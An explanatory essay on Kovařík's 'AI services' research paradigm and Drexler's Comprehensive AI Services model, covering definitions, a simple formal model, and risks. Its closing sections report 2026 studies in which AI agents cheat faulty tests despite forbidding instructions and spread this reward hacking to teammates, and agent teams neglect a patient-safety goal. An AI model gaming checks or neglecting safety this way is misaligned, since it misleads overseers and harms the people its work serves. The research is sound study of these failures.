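# Vojtěch Kovařík's "AI Services as a Research Paradigm"

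## What are AI services, and why did Kovařík want a research framework for them?

*AI Services as a Research Paradigm*, by Vojtěch Kovařík, is a short post published on 20 April 2020 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. It introduces a longer Google document, "Systems of Services as a Paradigm for AI Alignment". AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of its theory concerns a single, very capable AI system that pursues goals in the world. Kovařík instead considers the possibility that advanced AI takes the form of many limited systems, each doing a job for someone and many of them relying on one another.

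Kovařík came to alignment from mathematics and game theory, and works mostly on systemic risks. He took his starting picture of AI from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report of about 200 pages published in January 2019 by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford.

### Drexler's model

Drexler wrote the report as a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in reply to discussions among AI safety researchers. In those discussions, researchers tended to equate advanced AI with one kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system with general abilities that pursues open-ended goals over time and improves itself. Kovařík calls this "agent-like" AGI. Drexler thought it fitted poorly with the AI that engineers were building, which he saw as a growing set of separate capabilities,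 such as translating, recognising speech and searching the internet. Some of these might involve agents, but they did not have to.

He calls these capabilities services, which he defines as "tasks performed to serve a client". The client may be a person or another program. LessWrong's short definition adds the limits that matter most for safety. It defines an AI service as an AI system that performs some task within limits on what it delivers, the resources it uses and the time it takes. An agent-like AGI differs because both its goals and the period over which it pursues them are open-ended. Drexler says it makes more sense to describe an autonomous system that acts for itself, rather than for a client, by its goals than by any service it performs.

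Drexler's standard example is language translation. A translation system takes in a text in one language, puts out a text in another, and then stops. Doing this very well may still take enormous knowledge, since a system that translates chemistry textbooks will do better if it has, in some form, learned chemistry. Drexler points to Google's neural translation system, which engineers trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs. In a multilingual version, sentences with the same meaning ended up with similar internal encodings whatever their language, so the training had produced something like a representation of meaning. None of that knowledge makes the system do anything except translate. If developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, they discourage computation that doesn't help it translate. A service could therefore draw on superhuman knowledge of the world and still have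 a narrow job.

It is less clear how far the example generalises. Translation is unusually self-contained, since it only turns one text into another. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like this. He contrasts translation with an autonomous corporation that maximises profit without constraint, where the same broad understanding could create enormous risks.

Most sizeable services also use other services. A service for designing aircraft, for example, would call on narrower services to understand the customer's request or apply knowledge of physics. Drexler borrows this way of thinking from software engineering, where programmers routinely separate what a component does from how it does it. An analyst who thinks this way starts with a behaviour that somebody wants and asks what combination of parts could provide it, rather than starting with a complicated system and asking how it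 will behave.

Drexler argues that services can also build AI systems, because that work is itself a collection of tasks. Otherwise, AI services would still be only a large set of tools that people had to build by hand. He reasons that advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks, step by step. Since the parts of AI research and development that machines do not yet perform are human tasks, people will be able to automate all of AI research and development. The argument depends almost entirely on the first premise, which Drexler does not try to prove but adopts as a hypothesis for anyone who takes advanced AI seriously. He could already cite early cases from 2017, in which researchers used automated search to tune neural network settings, discover training algorithms and find better network designs, although people still had to define the space that each search covered.

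Suppose someone wants a tool that does not exist yet. In Drexler's model, one service interprets the request and asks for clarification, and others suggest a design, build the system and test it. After release, more services monitor the tool, assess user feedback and produce upgrades. The resulting tool is itself a new service. Some services made this way help build AI, so AI progress can accelerate itself, with no obvious limit to its speed. Drexler treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In his model the whole pool of development services has that ability, so no single service needs it. He calls the model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), "comprehensive" because the services would come to cover practically any task, including developing new services.

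In the older picture of AGI, AI also improves AI, but the improvement happens inside one system that repeatedly rewrites itself and becomes more capable each time. Drexler separates the developer from the product. A translation program doesn't need to be able to write translation programs, and each released version can be fixed software that developers test before anyone uses it. He lists some of the jobs in AI research, including inventing training algorithms, constructing benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. These jobs are only loosely connected, and none of them requires competence at everything. Combining them all in one autonomous agent would make the engineering harder and, he argues, would not improve performance.

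This is why Drexler describes general-purpose, self-transforming agents as "potential (and potentially dangerous) products—not components" of AI development. Other agents fit into CAIS easily. If a client wants a system that plans and acts in the world, such as a self-driving car, development services could supply a stable agent with a definite task. They could also supply an agent-like AGI, and Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents of that kind. He expects advanced services to make such agents easier to build, and thinks someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. But he claims that very capable AI can be developed without first building an agent-like AGI, and that such a system would offer no compelling value to people who already had the services.

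The difference matters for safety because it changes what people can inspect. In CAIS, new capabilities are developed in the open, across components that engineers can test separately and check against independent rivals. In the classic AGI model, the same work happens inside one opaque system, and testers have to consider that the system may have reasons to deceive them. Drexler presents the openness of CAIS as an advantage in principle; nobody had built such systems when he wrote. In slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, a speaker at a January 2019 conference described CAIS as "a framework, not a blueprint", and as a way of approaching safety problems that does not by itself solve them.

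### How the post came about

Kovařík began the report at the 2019/2020 AI Safety Research Program, in a group of six with Cara Selvarajah, Chris van Merwijk, Francisco Carvalho, Jan Kulveit and Tushant Jha. According to the program's own account, *AISRP 2019*, 20 students and junior researchers worked in small teams between October 2019 and March 2020. The group planned to survey the technical problems in CAIS and study one in detail. They had already read *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Kovařík credits with many useful insights into the nature of advanced service systems, but he found that Drexler had put less emphasis on how to use the idea in technical research. The group was not sure what the problems in CAIS were, how to model them, or how to define the basic concepts.

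Drexler's loose terminology makes AI services hard to study mathematically. In his preface, he admits that his way of describing basic concepts shifted over the years of writing, and that he made only a modest effort to harmonise the terms afterwards. Even the word "service" has two meanings. Drexler defines services as tasks, while LessWrong defines a service as the system that performs the task. Most readers can tolerate this ambiguity, but a mathematician who wants to state a theorem about services has to know which meaning applies.

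There is also a deeper mismatch between the goals of building services and proving them safe. Drexler stresses that nobody who builds a translation system writes down a formal specification of what translation is. The training data, the measure of success and the limits on computing resources define the task implicitly, and he takes this as a sign that developers can keep services focused without solving hard problems of definition. This is encouraging for engineers, but someone who hopes to prove that a system of services will stay safe has to start by writing the missing specification.

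The group eventually made some progress on more specific problems, but Kovařík still thought it worth writing a separate introduction to what seemed essential about service systems. This became the long document. He also offers it as a collection of pieces that had helped him have productive conversations about the topic. He wrote the text himself, but many of the ideas came from the other five, who also gave him a lot of feedback. He warns that they might not agree with all of its arguments or its framing.

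### What Kovařík changed

Kovařík changes the scope of Drexler's model in two ways and gives a reason for each.

Drexler writes mainly about comprehensive services, which together could do anything an AGI could. Kovařík wanted to cover a broader class of systems. He is concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, and he expects it to come from radically transformative AI. Services could transform the world without being comprehensive. For example, they might automate most of military planning and weapons design while people still ran the schools, courts and hospitals. That world would be far from CAIS, so researchers would need to study the danger before services became comprehensive.

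The other change is that the long document covers hybrid systems, in which AI performs some of the services and people or institutions perform others. Kovařík expects AI services, however advanced they become, to stay closely connected to services "implemented on humans". A court or a hospital can be seen as a cluster of services because it takes in cases or patients, its staff perform tasks for one another, and it produces something a client wanted. Kovařík is still primarily interested in the AI part, but he includes the rest because the effect of an AI service on the world depends on what surrounds it, and a study of the AI components alone would miss that.

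Drexler had allowed for this. He observes that high-level services depend on lower-level ones in both the human and computational worlds, and his model of automated research accommodates human developers in any role. But people appear in his argument mainly as clients, or as supervisors who guide and monitor the work. In a hybrid system they are also components, and a failure can start with them or pass through them.

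Both changes make the framework apply sooner, to systems well short of Drexler's limiting case. They also widen its scope to include a great deal of ordinary economic and political life.

### The long document and the case for it

The long document does not turn up in web searches, so readers have to rely on the post's annotated outline, passages quoted by commenters, and a summary that the AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote for his Alignment Newsletter. According to the outline, the document has six parts. After an introduction, Kovařík explains the basic concepts (tasks, services and systems of services) with many examples, then describes several kinds of model, including a "simple abstract model" of his own. The fourth part discusses how to generate and sort research questions, then gives a list of them that he calls reasonably wide but not exhaustive. The last two parts cover existing fields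 of study that seem relevant, and suggestions for reading and further work.

In his April 2020 post, Kovařík briefly suggests that the service view might expose some new problems for technical alignment research and offer a new point of view on existing ones. He does little in the post to demonstrate either benefit. In a comment below it, he adds that most of the classical AI safety problems seem to him to reappear in systems of services, sometimes inside one service and sometimes as a property of the whole system. He also says there that he does not yet know how to translate between the two settings, or how far a translation makes sense.

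A more concrete benefit would be a closer examination of Drexler's report. Kovařík thinks the report contains important hypotheses that Drexler stated only informally. He proposes that researchers map out the assumptions behind them, then choose particular hypotheses to make precise and explore further. This work would be as useful to readers who doubt Drexler's conclusions as to those who accept them, since it would show which assumptions the conclusions need.

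His remaining reason is that AI "currently takes the form of services, rather than agents", so talk of services may be easier to follow for the public, people in AI policy, and AI researchers outside the "long-termist" community, whose main concern is the far future. Someone who finds a scheming superintelligence far-fetched may still understand what happens when a bank's fraud filter and customer service line both go wrong on the same day. This argument relies on a description of AI products in 2020, so it weakens as more of the products people use are agents.

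## How does the framework describe tasks, services and systems of services?

Kovařík assumes that the context supplies some description of the world, and informally defines a task by a starting state and one or more desired end states. Accomplishing the task means changing the world from the starting state into one of the end states. In a translation task, the world starts with a German text and ends with an English version as well. If the task is to build a client a house, the starting state is an empty plot, and the end states are the many possible situations in which a house the client likes stands on it.

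A service performs tasks, and it may be a program, a person or an office. A system of services is a set of services that use one another's outputs. These definitions don't specify how the work gets done. A fleet of robots and a family firm with a cement mixer can perform the same building task, so one could replace the other in a hybrid system without changing the task's description.

### What the two states leave out

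A starting state and an end state contain no information about what happens in between. *Initial States and Goals*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes achievement goals, which must hold in the final state, from maintenance goals, which must hold in every state on the way there. Maintenance goals often concern safety, such as "nobody gets hurt on the building site", and Kovařík's definition cannot express them directly. A researcher could include in each state a record of everything that has happened so far, so that an end state with an accident in its record would not count as success. But each state would then be a history, and there would be vastly more states. Services that run indefinitely are also hard to describe with this definition. A bank's fraud filter has no end state, so one would have to treat each payment as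 a separate task.

A harder problem is accounting for a task's effects on the rest of the world. "A house that the client likes stands on the plot" is still true if the builders flattened the neighbour's garden. The long document linked this kind of difficulty to the frame problem, which it described as identifying which consequences of a task matter and which people can ignore. Shah objected to this description. In his account, the consequences of an action go unnoticed by default, so somebody has to laboriously specify everything that should not change. Kovařík then corrected the text.

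*Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, from the same textbook, illustrates the difficulty with a robot whose world has only 64 states. A programmer can list in a table where each action leads from each state. Most actions have no effect on whether a person called Sam wants coffee, but the programmer can't state that fact just once in the table. And if the programmer adds another feature, such as the robot's battery level, every state has to change. This is tedious with 64 states, but nobody could list everything in a town that a house-building service should leave alone.

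Drexler's partial answer is to limit a service's objective in place, time and purpose, so that training does not reward effects outside those limits. Developers can also penalise unintended effects that people would care about, so that stronger optimisation reduces them. They still need a way to recognise such effects. Drexler would use a model that predicts what people approve of, which moves much of the frame problem into another service.

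Drexler also describes tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region, like a tile. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a service that nobody has built yet. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as long lists of numbers, and he thinks developers could train similar representations of tasks and services, so that the distance between a task and a service predicts how well the service would do the task. Finding a service would then mean looking up near neighbours, which one algorithm he cites can do among more than ten million items in milliseconds. When a task falls into a gap, a service that develops other services could fill it. This description helps with finding the right service but, unlike Kovařík's definition, doesn't give a test for when a task is complete.

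### Rulers and twitch-bots

Shah's more serious complaint is that the definition is far too broad. "Become supreme ruler of the world" has a starting state and an end state, so it counts as a task, although it sounds like the goal of a dangerous agent. "Twitching randomly" also counts, so a machine that only twitches is a service. Shah said he did not have a much better definition and preferred to rely on the intuitive meaning of "task".

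Kovařík considered a twitch-bot a valid service, just a stupid one that he hoped nobody would want to build or pay for. He suggested that the problem with the would-be ruler might lie in the definition of a service, not the definition of a task. His example was the task of building him a house that he will like, which different builders could approach in different ways. A very service-like builder could ask him some routine questions, choose a matching model and follow a recipe that calls on other services. A very agent-like builder might lobby the council to loosen the building code, or try to change his taste because that is easier than changing the house.

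Shah replied that he had no strong opinion about which definition was at fault, but that the two together fail to capture the essential difference between a service and an agent.

He seems to be right, and the other definitions in use only partly fix the problem. Drexler requires a client, which excludes random twitching unless somebody orders it. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* requires bounded results, resources and time, which arguably excludes ruling the world. A definition with both requirements would exclude both of Shah's examples. But rewording "task" still won't be enough, because in Kovařík's own example of the house, an agent-like builder could lobby the council while serving a client and keeping to a budget and a deadline.

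### The simple abstract model

In the long document's "simple abstract model", as Shah summarises it, each service takes inputs and produces outputs, and developers train it on a loss function. The services connect to one another, and people may provide some of them. Finally, the system generates utilities for the humans, which are numbers that measure how well things turn out for them. The notation below is a compact way to write these steps and is not Kovařík's.

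Number the services from 1 to *n*.

1. Service *i* receives an input *xᵢ* and produces an output *yᵢ* = *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*), where *fᵢ* is the function that turns its inputs into outputs.
2. The input *xᵢ* can include material from outside the system, such as a client's request, and the outputs of other services. If service 2 uses what service 1 produces, then *y₁* is part of *x₂*. Drawing an arrow from 1 to 2 in every such case gives a network. The network may contain loops, since a service that monitors a product can send its findings back to the service that designed it.
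3. For each AI service, developers choose a loss function *Lᵢ*, which gives higher numbers to worse outputs. Training looks for a function *fᵢ* with a low average loss.
4. For a human service, *fᵢ* stands for whatever the person or office does with the input. There is no *Lᵢ* in the same sense, though pay and rules do some of the same work.
5. The outputs together bring about an outcome *w*, and each affected person *k* receives a utility *uₖ*(*w*).

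The loss in the third step explains how a service came to behave as it does, but this doesn't mean that the finished service tries to lower its loss. A released version can be fixed software, as in Drexler's model, and then it no longer receives the training signal.

These five steps do not tie the losses to the utilities. Developers choose *Lᵢ*, often because it is easy to measure, while *uₖ* depends on what happens to people afterwards.

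The model also leaves open how much work counts as one service. Drexler sketches an AI system for engineering design with a conversational layer that talks to the client, a layer that turns informal wishes into technical specifications, a core that repeatedly proposes, simulates and scores designs, and a library that stores useful designs. A researcher could represent this system as one service or as four. Representing it as one hides connections that a researcher might want to study, without making the work itself any simpler.

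### A house that costs too much to keep

In an invented example, a hybrid system builds a house. An AI questionnaire service asks the client what she wants and passes her answers to an AI design service. She signs off on the design, a permit office staffed by people checks it, and a construction service builds the house. The design service has two designs to choose from. Its loss is 1 minus the client's approval at sign-off, where approval runs from 0 to 1.

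| Design | Approval at sign-off | Loss | Client's lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 |

Design A looks better at sign-off but costs much more to maintain, which sign-off doesn't take into account. The design service picks A because it has the lower loss. The permit office finds that A meets the building code, and the construction service follows the drawings exactly. Every service has done its task well, but the client gets a utility of 5 when she could have had 8. A more capable design service would not help her, because it would only find designs like A more reliably.

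One remedy is to add *λm* to the loss, where *m* is a design's upkeep and *λ* is the weight the developers give to it. Design B then wins if *λ*(*m*(A) − *m*(B)) is greater than 0.1, that is, if the weighted saving in upkeep exceeds A's lead in approval. Another remedy is to keep the loss and change the network so that a forecasting service shows the client the likely maintenance bills before she signs, which would probably lower her approval of A. Somebody who examined only the design service could easily miss this second option, which is at least one practical reason to draw the whole system.

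Approval is also a weak measure of success because the design service can raise it by improving the sales pitch instead of the house. Drexler describes this as a general problem for AI advisers. If developers train an adviser to produce good results, they also train it to get its advice accepted, because rejected advice produces no results. He proposes that developers instead score the result on the assumption that the client follows the advice.

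In the house example, if approval is the probability that the client signs and a refused design is worth zero, the expected result is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for A and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 for B. This score favours B, but the service could still raise it by persuading the client harder, making her more likely to sign. If the score instead assumes that she signs, it is 5 for A and 8 for B whatever the probability, so persuasion gains the service nothing. Somebody or something still has to estimate the 5 and the 8, which means predicting how the client will get on with a house over decades. Drexler accepts that the advice will be only as good as these estimates.

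### A formal framework or a vocabulary?

While reading the long document, Shah wondered why the model needed utilities for the humans, then found that the document never used the model. Kovařík did not dispute this. When Shah posted a draft newsletter summary that gave the model a central place, Kovařík replied that he had never intended the text to revolve around it. Shah revised the summary to put the model last and describe it as something future work could build on.

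The model seems to be a sketch of a formal framework, and so far it is mostly a vocabulary. Almost anything fits its five steps, including a company, a market, and an agent-like AGI, which fits as a single service with an extremely capable *fᵢ*. Because the model excludes so little, proving that a system of services is safe would require much stronger assumptions, for example about which functions training can produce or how errors travel along the arrows. The mismatch in the house example needed only a loss and a utility, and an economist could describe the same mismatch in much the same way for a human architect who works on commission.

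This is a little awkward for the document, because it attributes the lack of research following Drexler's report to the difficulty of formalising tasks and services. That attribution comes from Shah's summary, and Kovařík agreed with the points in it. The document's own definitions only partly formalise tasks and services. Still, a shared vocabulary can be useful before there are any theorems. Someone who has to write down a loss for each service and a utility for each person will probably notice when nobody is measuring upkeep.

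### Sorting the research questions

Kovařík thought the long document's scheme for classifying research questions was as important as the list that follows it. Shah had left the scheme out of his draft to save space, but added it when Kovařík pointed this out.

One distinction in the classification is whether a problem involves one human or many. With one client, there is only one utility function, and design B is clearly better. With more people, it can become unclear which design is better. Suppose design B also shades the neighbour's garden and costs him 4 units of utility, while A does him no harm. Adding the two people's utilities gives 5 for A and 4 for B, so A now looks better, although the client still prefers to live in B. Adding is only one option, and Drexler notes that there is no canonical way to combine the utilities of several agents. Researchers who study the one-person case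 can concentrate on making the services do what that person wants, but those who study the many-person case also have to decide what the system should aim for when people want different things.

The document also groups some problems by whether the environment, the system or the users change. In the notation above, a change in the environment alters the inputs from outside, as when a design service trained on houses in dry regions starts to receive plots on a flood plain. A change in the system replaces one of the functions or moves an arrow. If the users change, the utilities may change too, and a loss that once tracked them reasonably well may stop doing so. Kovařík says all these problems have important technical components.

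### The call for a definition of agency

Kovařík also recognised the gap that Shah's objection about services and agents points to. The April 2020 post lists "Tools or agents?" as a research direction. Kovařík writes that many people seem to believe an agent-like AGI and a fully automated, comprehensive system of services could have similar capabilities but differ in some fundamental way. He finds the topic generally confused. He asks whether some framework could explain or dissolve the difference, and in particular whether a formal definition of agency separates the two. If the difference is real, researchers would also need to work out what it means to align each kind of AI.

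Drexler shows that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory is a poor basis for defining an agent, because its conditions are far too easy to meet. The theorem shows that if an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. A system that never acts meets the conditions, as does one that values all outcomes equally. So does a system that acts only once, because a single choice cannot be inconsistent with itself. A translation program that applies a fixed function to each text can't violate them either, so the definition would put it in the same class as an AI that is trying to rule the world.

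The scope of the goal seems to matter more. It is narrow for the translation program and open-ended for an agent-like AGI. A formal definition could try to measure how far ahead, and how widely, a system's choices depend on their consequences. This would separate the clear cases. It would have more trouble with the agent-like house builder, whose goal ends when the client gets her house but who influences much of the town in the process.

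The definition would also have to work for whole systems. Drexler points out that a group of rational agents need not maximise any single utility function, and that a client can consult one service and then its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent. He therefore thinks that a system of services need not form a single agent. But he grants that people could combine services into a system that behaves exactly like a single agent, and that agent-like behaviour could also emerge unintentionally.

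*Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* describes a later project, partly inspired by Drexler, that considers "ecosystems" of AI services with varying power, specialisation and agency. If agency does come in degrees, researchers would need a way to measure it instead of a yes-or-no definition. They would need to measure it in each service and in the network as a whole, since new connections might make the network more agent-like even if every service in it stayed the same.

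## What could go wrong in a system of AI services?

The long document's list of risks is known to include unwanted agency, errors that spread between services, correlated failures, maintenance, blackmail, side-channel attacks and unemployment. Drexler's report also has a chapter on the dangers of his own model, which only partly overlaps with Kovařík's list. Drexler worries mostly about what people might do with services that work well, while much of Kovařík's list concerns services that fail.

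| On the long document's list | Closest danger in Drexler's chapter |
|---|---|
| Unwanted agency | Connected services that begin to behave like an agent; people who build dangerous agents on purpose |
| Error propagation and correlated failure | None |
| Maintenance | None |
| Blackmail and side-channel attacks | Bad actors with better tools; threats to privacy |
| Unemployment | Disruption of jobs and businesses |
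| None known | Addictive services, and harmful ones that people welcome |

### Would services turn into agents?

Drexler tries to rebut two reasons to think that agent-like AGI is almost inevitable. The first is that any self-improving AI will become such an agent. He already answers this by separating the developer from the product. The second is that an agent-like AGI would be too valuable for people to resist building. Drexler replies that people want AI for what it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or disarming an opponent. No single job needs every ability, and development services can supply whatever is missing. Economic and military competition therefore don't in themselves require an agent with open-ended goals, although curiosity and old ambitions may lead someone to build one anyway.

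Part of this argument is true by definition. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in CAIS means effectively the same as "general" in AGI, so fully developed services could offer anything an AGI could. But the services might still be slower, or cost ten times as much. Kovařík says researchers should make Drexler's claim precise and explore it. He also asks how well narrow algorithms perform compared with general ones, and whether to expect economic pressure towards generality and perhaps even agent-like AGI. Researchers could test a version of the claim by fixing a set of tasks and comparing the cost of one general system with the cost of many specialised services, including their coordination.

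In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo expected coordination to be the weak point. He thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. He gave writing the essay as an example of a task that does not divide well. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while he wrote, and couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. Developers could let training discover the divisions, but then nobody might know what each part was for, and Ngo says that if such parts counted as services, so would each lobe of a human brain.

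He also described two ways in which services could become an agent. In the first, a chief executive becomes redundant once they can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it. Companies would then merge their narrow systems into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with the goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. In the second, developers train an overseer service to combine the others for arbitrary tasks. It would need broad knowledge and long-running plans, and if it had goals, it could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, which raises the question of cost again.

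Ngo also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it would be efficient to merge services that need similar ones. Large language models have largely confirmed this. When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he wrote that he had imagined specialised systems, whereas a single general technology could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a unified system would be more complex to build, and that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought. But he still thought his model fitted well, because developers were adapting general models to focused roles through further training and prompts. A system can evidently be general without having open-ended goals. Drexler did not find this very reassuring, since a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also act out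 the worst kinds of agent.

Kovařík's remark in 2020 that AI came as services, not agents, no longer describes the products on sale. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI has opened its Dots assistants to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, using accounts the customer connects. Each has its own cloud computer and is always on, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). An always-on assistant fits badly with a definition of services that requires bounded time.

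Still, OpenAI measures its agents' performance on jobs such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, each of which has a client and a clear end. Since November 2026, OpenAI has also sent different tasks to different underlying models to save computing power. GPT-6.2 Sol, one of the newer models, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. The customer deals with one agent, but several models do the work behind it. Economic pressure seems to push both towards a single assistant, which customers find convenient, and towards multiple models, since using the cheapest one that can do each job saves money. Neither pressure obviously requires an AI with open-ended goals of its own.

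Drexler grants that agency might also appear without anybody intending it. He wants engineers to study which designs avoid it, and agent theorists to study what it would look like. Jan Kulveit, who belonged to Kovařík's group, has a broader idea called the box inversion hypothesis, which grew out of discussions at a 2018 retreat where Drexler was a central participant. People who worry about a single superintelligence imagine it in a box it might escape. Kulveit instead puts humanity in the box, with an increasingly powerful ecosystem of AI services pressing on it from outside. He proposes that many safety problems in one picture have a counterpart in the other.

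For example, a training process could produce a part inside an AI system that pursues a goal of its own. In the inverted version, competition among services pushes the whole system towards a goal that nobody chose and that no single service has. Kulveit compares this to scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications because their rivals do. The total amount of money stays the same, everybody loses research time, and anyone who stops loses their funding. The example shows that a system can move towards an outcome none of its members wants, but it is weaker evidence of agency, because a funding system doesn't plan or defend itself. Kulveit says the correspondence is inexact and that he has no satisfactory formal version of it.

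How much this matters for research depends on where most of the danger lies. Ngo thought systems of services were much less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe, so technical researchers should concentrate on agents. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth lowers it by five percentage points, which is more than the 4.5 points gained by cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths. By 2023, Kulveit guessed that most of the unaddressed existential risk came from AI ecosystems. Both relied on judgement, and Ngo said he was less confident in this argument than in his others.

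### Errors that spread and checks that fail together

Suppose ten services work in a chain, each is right 99% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result. (These figures, and those for the checkers below, are only illustrations.) If the mistakes are independent, the chain fails about 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A chain of a hundred such services would fail about 63% of the time, even though tests of any one service would find it wrong in only one case in a hundred.

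An obvious remedy is to add checks. If three checkers each miss 10% of faults, and they miss them independently, all three will miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time. But suppose that half of each one's misses have a shared cause, perhaps because developers trained all three on data that lacked the same kind of fault. The shared cause then hides 5% of faults from every checker, and the probability that a fault gets past all three is

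0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501.

This is about 5%, fifty times the rate for independent checkers. Adding more checkers of the same kind would hardly help, because the 5% would still get through. Correlated failures don't harm a chain in this way. If all ten services in the first example failed on the same cases, the chain would fail only 1% of the time.

Correlated failure is therefore a particular problem for Drexler, who relies heavily on checks by independent rivals and says that diversity among AI systems is essential to those checks. He also reports an argument that several superintelligent agents would think too much alike to serve as independent checks on one another. The same worry applies to services if developers build most of them on a few general models.

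*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows the effect of similarity in an experiment where nine agents chose where to send requests. A group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to option A and at least two to option B. Each agent also saw a number. With a model called Sol, none of the 24 groups in which all nine agents saw the same number completed all eight jobs. The researchers then rearranged the same numbers so that every agent in a group saw a different one, and nine of the 24 groups completed all eight. Across all the groups, almost the same number of requests went to A in both arrangements, but in the second, the agents within a group no longer all did the same thing.

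### Groups of agents in experiments

Three other papers from 2026 compare AI agents in groups with agents working alone. Most of these agents would count as services under the looser definitions, since each had a limited job to do for someone.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each contained a faulty test, which every correct program failed. Their instructions forbade them to get round the test and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents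 who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In the simple abstract model, this corresponds to a change in the agents' inputs while their functions stayed the same.

Rejecting the cheats only partly deterred other agents. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that they also learn a working method from the record. He then built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%.

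The spread of cheating had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and when agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. In one team experiment where cheating started by itself, a third of the agents cheated before they had seen anyone's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Single agents that read the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, so teamwork itself was not the cause.

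In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that looks more like neglect. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It was impossible to meet both goals, and the researchers wanted to see which one would be sacrificed. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

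Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With the two weakest models, the gaps were only about one and five points. On another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

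Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in the sepsis teams kept to their own modules and were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it harmed patients, or fix the problem when they did notice. Controlling statistically for these three behaviours removed 84% of the single agent's safety advantage. The evidence for this explanation was weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. The AI annotator that identified the behaviours also knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support each one with a quotation from the transcript.

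Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap. The best remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system. A method that mainly tests components separately could miss such failures, because each programmer could deliver a sound module while nobody checked what the modules did together. However, the study covers only Claude models and deliberately puts safety in conflict with cost, so it provides little evidence about how often teams would neglect safety in easier circumstances.

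The agents in those teams shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, instead gave each agent a different user and made the users compete for something, such as a computing budget or appointments at a clinic. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, they compared these teams with one coordinator that served everybody. When users competed for a computing budget, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. Agents in larger teams were also more often idle. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

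Some failures occurred because an agent acted before reading its messages. In a setting where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, one user always had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent this request, but had read it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. When the researchers repeated the Opus 5 teams' failed runs with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 45% when they repeated the runs without the rule. At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

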